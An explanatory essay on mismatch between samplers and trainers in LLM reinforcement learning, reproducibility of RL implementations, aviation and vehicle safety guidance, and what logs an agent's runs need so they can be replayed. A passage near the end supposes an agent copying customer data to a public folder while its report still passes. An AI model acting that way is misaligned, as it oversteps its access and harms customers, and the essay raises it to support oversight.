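Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses one program, such as vLLM, to sample answers and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm therefore updates a policy that differs slightly from the one that produced the data.

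*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with a sampler called VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the sampler, and measured its reward in training and on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Sampler | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
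|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The average disagreement per token between the sampler and the trainer was small, but in a smaller model the largest differences in log probability were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one sentence, the sampler's most likely continuation was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break.

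PPO and GRPO divide a token's new probability by its old one, and engineers can take the old probability from either the trainer or the sampler. In the smaller model, the reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero with the trainer's old probability and fell to about 0.4 with the sampler's, while VeXact kept it around 0.93. The sampler's is correct because the model used it to choose the token. But the trainer still computes the update with its own arithmetic, and the effect may not carry over to the sampler. In a check on the first ten steps of a run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, compared with none under VeXact. An improvement that a safety team measures in the trainer may therefore be partly missing from the deployed model, which runs on serving software.

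Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why some tokens suffer more than others. Let p be the trainer's probability for a token, q the sampler's, and ε the difference between their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). Then

p/q = 1 + (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.5 for one with p = 0.1. The worst discrepancies occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding error can change which ones a token goes through.

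Multiplying each token's gradient by p/q corrects the mismatch on average, but a few very large ratios make the estimate noisy, so engineers cap the ratio. A fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model is unsure of. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant. This cap treats a given ε the same way however confident the model is, and it gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three models they trained.

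*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. It treats the mismatch as an optimisation failure that grows with gradient noise during training, and stabilises runs by lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer. The two findings are compatible, because the VeXact runs show that removing the rounding differences can prevent a collapse, while a lower learning rate may keep the same differences from building up.

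Training can also be made repeatable. LMSYS reports that two separate training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves after its engineers switched the attention code, the communication between processors and the matrix library to deterministic versions. Repeatability alone doesn't remove the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, because each can consistently reproduce different rounding errors.

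### Two programs for the same algorithm

Larger differences come from the code that implements the algorithm. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five agents per game. Three of the implementations beat a professional human tester in 50% of trials, and the other two in less than 15%.

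Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. One cause was the maximum length of an episode. Two of them stopped each game after 108,000 frames, but the original, OpenAI's Baselines, let games run longer. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points, while the other two averaged 0.88 and 0.95 million. With the same limit, Baselines' average fell to 0.85 million. Applying this limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, but the researchers could not explain the differences in the other six.

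Hundal and colleagues then used a different implementation to repeat part of an earlier study, which had looked for the best DDPG settings on a simulated running robot. Two of the three conclusions they checked did not hold. The earlier study had found one network size and one reward scale to be best, but in the new runs a smaller network did as well as the recommended one, and all three reward scales did equally well. The recommended batch size was still best. I would be cautious about blaming the code for all of this, because they also applied their own statistical criteria to five agents per setting, and training runs vary a great deal between seeds. But the choice of implementation clearly matters in the PPO comparison, and the researchers found 23 papers that had assumed it does not.

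Readers therefore can't reproduce the agent if the report includes only "we used PPO". The report also has to include the library, its version, and the version of the environment, which set the frame limit.

### What aviation and automotive guidance asks

In its Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes data recording among its building blocks for trustworthy AI, both to monitor safety in operation and to support the investigation of incidents and accidents. It also lists safety investigators among the people who need explanations of what a system did. In a separate proposal, EASA sets out aviation specifications based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include automatic logging of events. A stochastic policy can meet a demand for records as well as a deterministic one if the log includes its random draws.

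Issue 02 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and defers reinforcement learning to a later issue. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA has put out for consultation, adds reinforcement learning. It was still a proposal when EASA (2026) presented its approach to a conference of aviation authorities in September.

The industry standard ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, is narrower. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing it, the first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in use, and it excludes the two most critical classes of airborne function. A second issue will cover reinforcement learning. The committee hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due at the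 end of December. The page lists a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning for June 2027.

According to the same page, AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This is misleading for the models that the first issue covers. A network with frozen weights and a fixed order of arithmetic always gives the same output for the same input, even if that output is hard to predict for untested inputs.

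ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in production vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and focuses on machine learning in general rather than on particular methods. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

The scope of these documents depends on how a model learns, how critical its function is and what kind of vehicle it runs in, not on whether a policy draws its actions at random. The first issue of ARP6983 excludes both deterministic and stochastic policies trained by reinforcement learning. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, at Delft University of Technology, conclude that existing aviation rules offer no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning, and propose their own requirements. Switching off the random draw doesn't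 solve that problem, though it may make the evidence easier to produce.

### Whether the run itself has to repeat

Thinking Machines Lab calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" and objects to engineers who dismiss small numerical differences because the system is already random. Those differences can hide bugs, as they did in the training collapses.

Steven Sklar's *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) takes the opposite view of AI that writes software. Sklar once considered varying output a severe limitation, but now argues that only the result has to be exact. Many different programs solve the same problem correctly, so it doesn't matter if the model writes a different one each time. Sklar recommends having the model build tools that each do one job precisely, testing them, and then letting agents call them.

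Checking only the result works for software because someone can test a program before using it and discard it if it fails. A program that passes will behave the same way however it was produced. But an agent that steers a car or deletes a record has already acted by the time anyone checks the result. The check may also miss what the agent did along the way. If an agent copies customer data to a public folder while producing a correct sales report, the report will still pass its test, and the team will need the run's history to find out what happened.

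How repeatable a run needs to be depends on what the agent can do before someone checks its work. Exact repetition is convenient but not essential if every output must first pass a reliable test. When actions take effect immediately, the team needs a record detailed enough to replay the run, whether or not the policy is deterministic.

Checking a recorded run doesn't always require identical arithmetic. An investigator who has the full text of a language model's run can feed it back one token at a time and compute how likely each recorded token was. Every step starts from the recorded history, so rounding differences shift the probabilities slightly but cannot change the text that follows. For a robot, the investigator can give the policy the logged observations and compare its actions with the logged ones, stopping at the first mismatch because later observations depend on what the robot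 actually did. Bit-for-bit repetition matters more when the investigator wants to change one input and see what the agent would have done instead. Without it, a changed answer might come from the new input or from rounding differences on a busier server.

### What to record

For each run, the log should contain enough for someone outside the team to replay it:

- the exact weights, with a checksum, and whether the random draw was on, with the temperature or σ
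- every input as the policy received it, including instructions, memory, tool results and the time of arrival
- the draws themselves, or the seed, the generator and the number of draws already used
- the probability of the chosen action, the action the policy proposed, what the safety filter changed and what the machine carried out
- the versions of the serving software, the safety filter and any simulator, with settings such as episode limits
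- the model and number of processors, the number format, and whether a deterministic mode was on

For training, the team should also record the algorithm's library and version, all the seeds, the order of the data, and the probability the sampler assigned to each token when it drew it, since the trainer may later compute different values. Before deployment, the team should replay a few runs on a different machine of the same type, because a missing item is easy to add then and may be impossible to recover after an accident.
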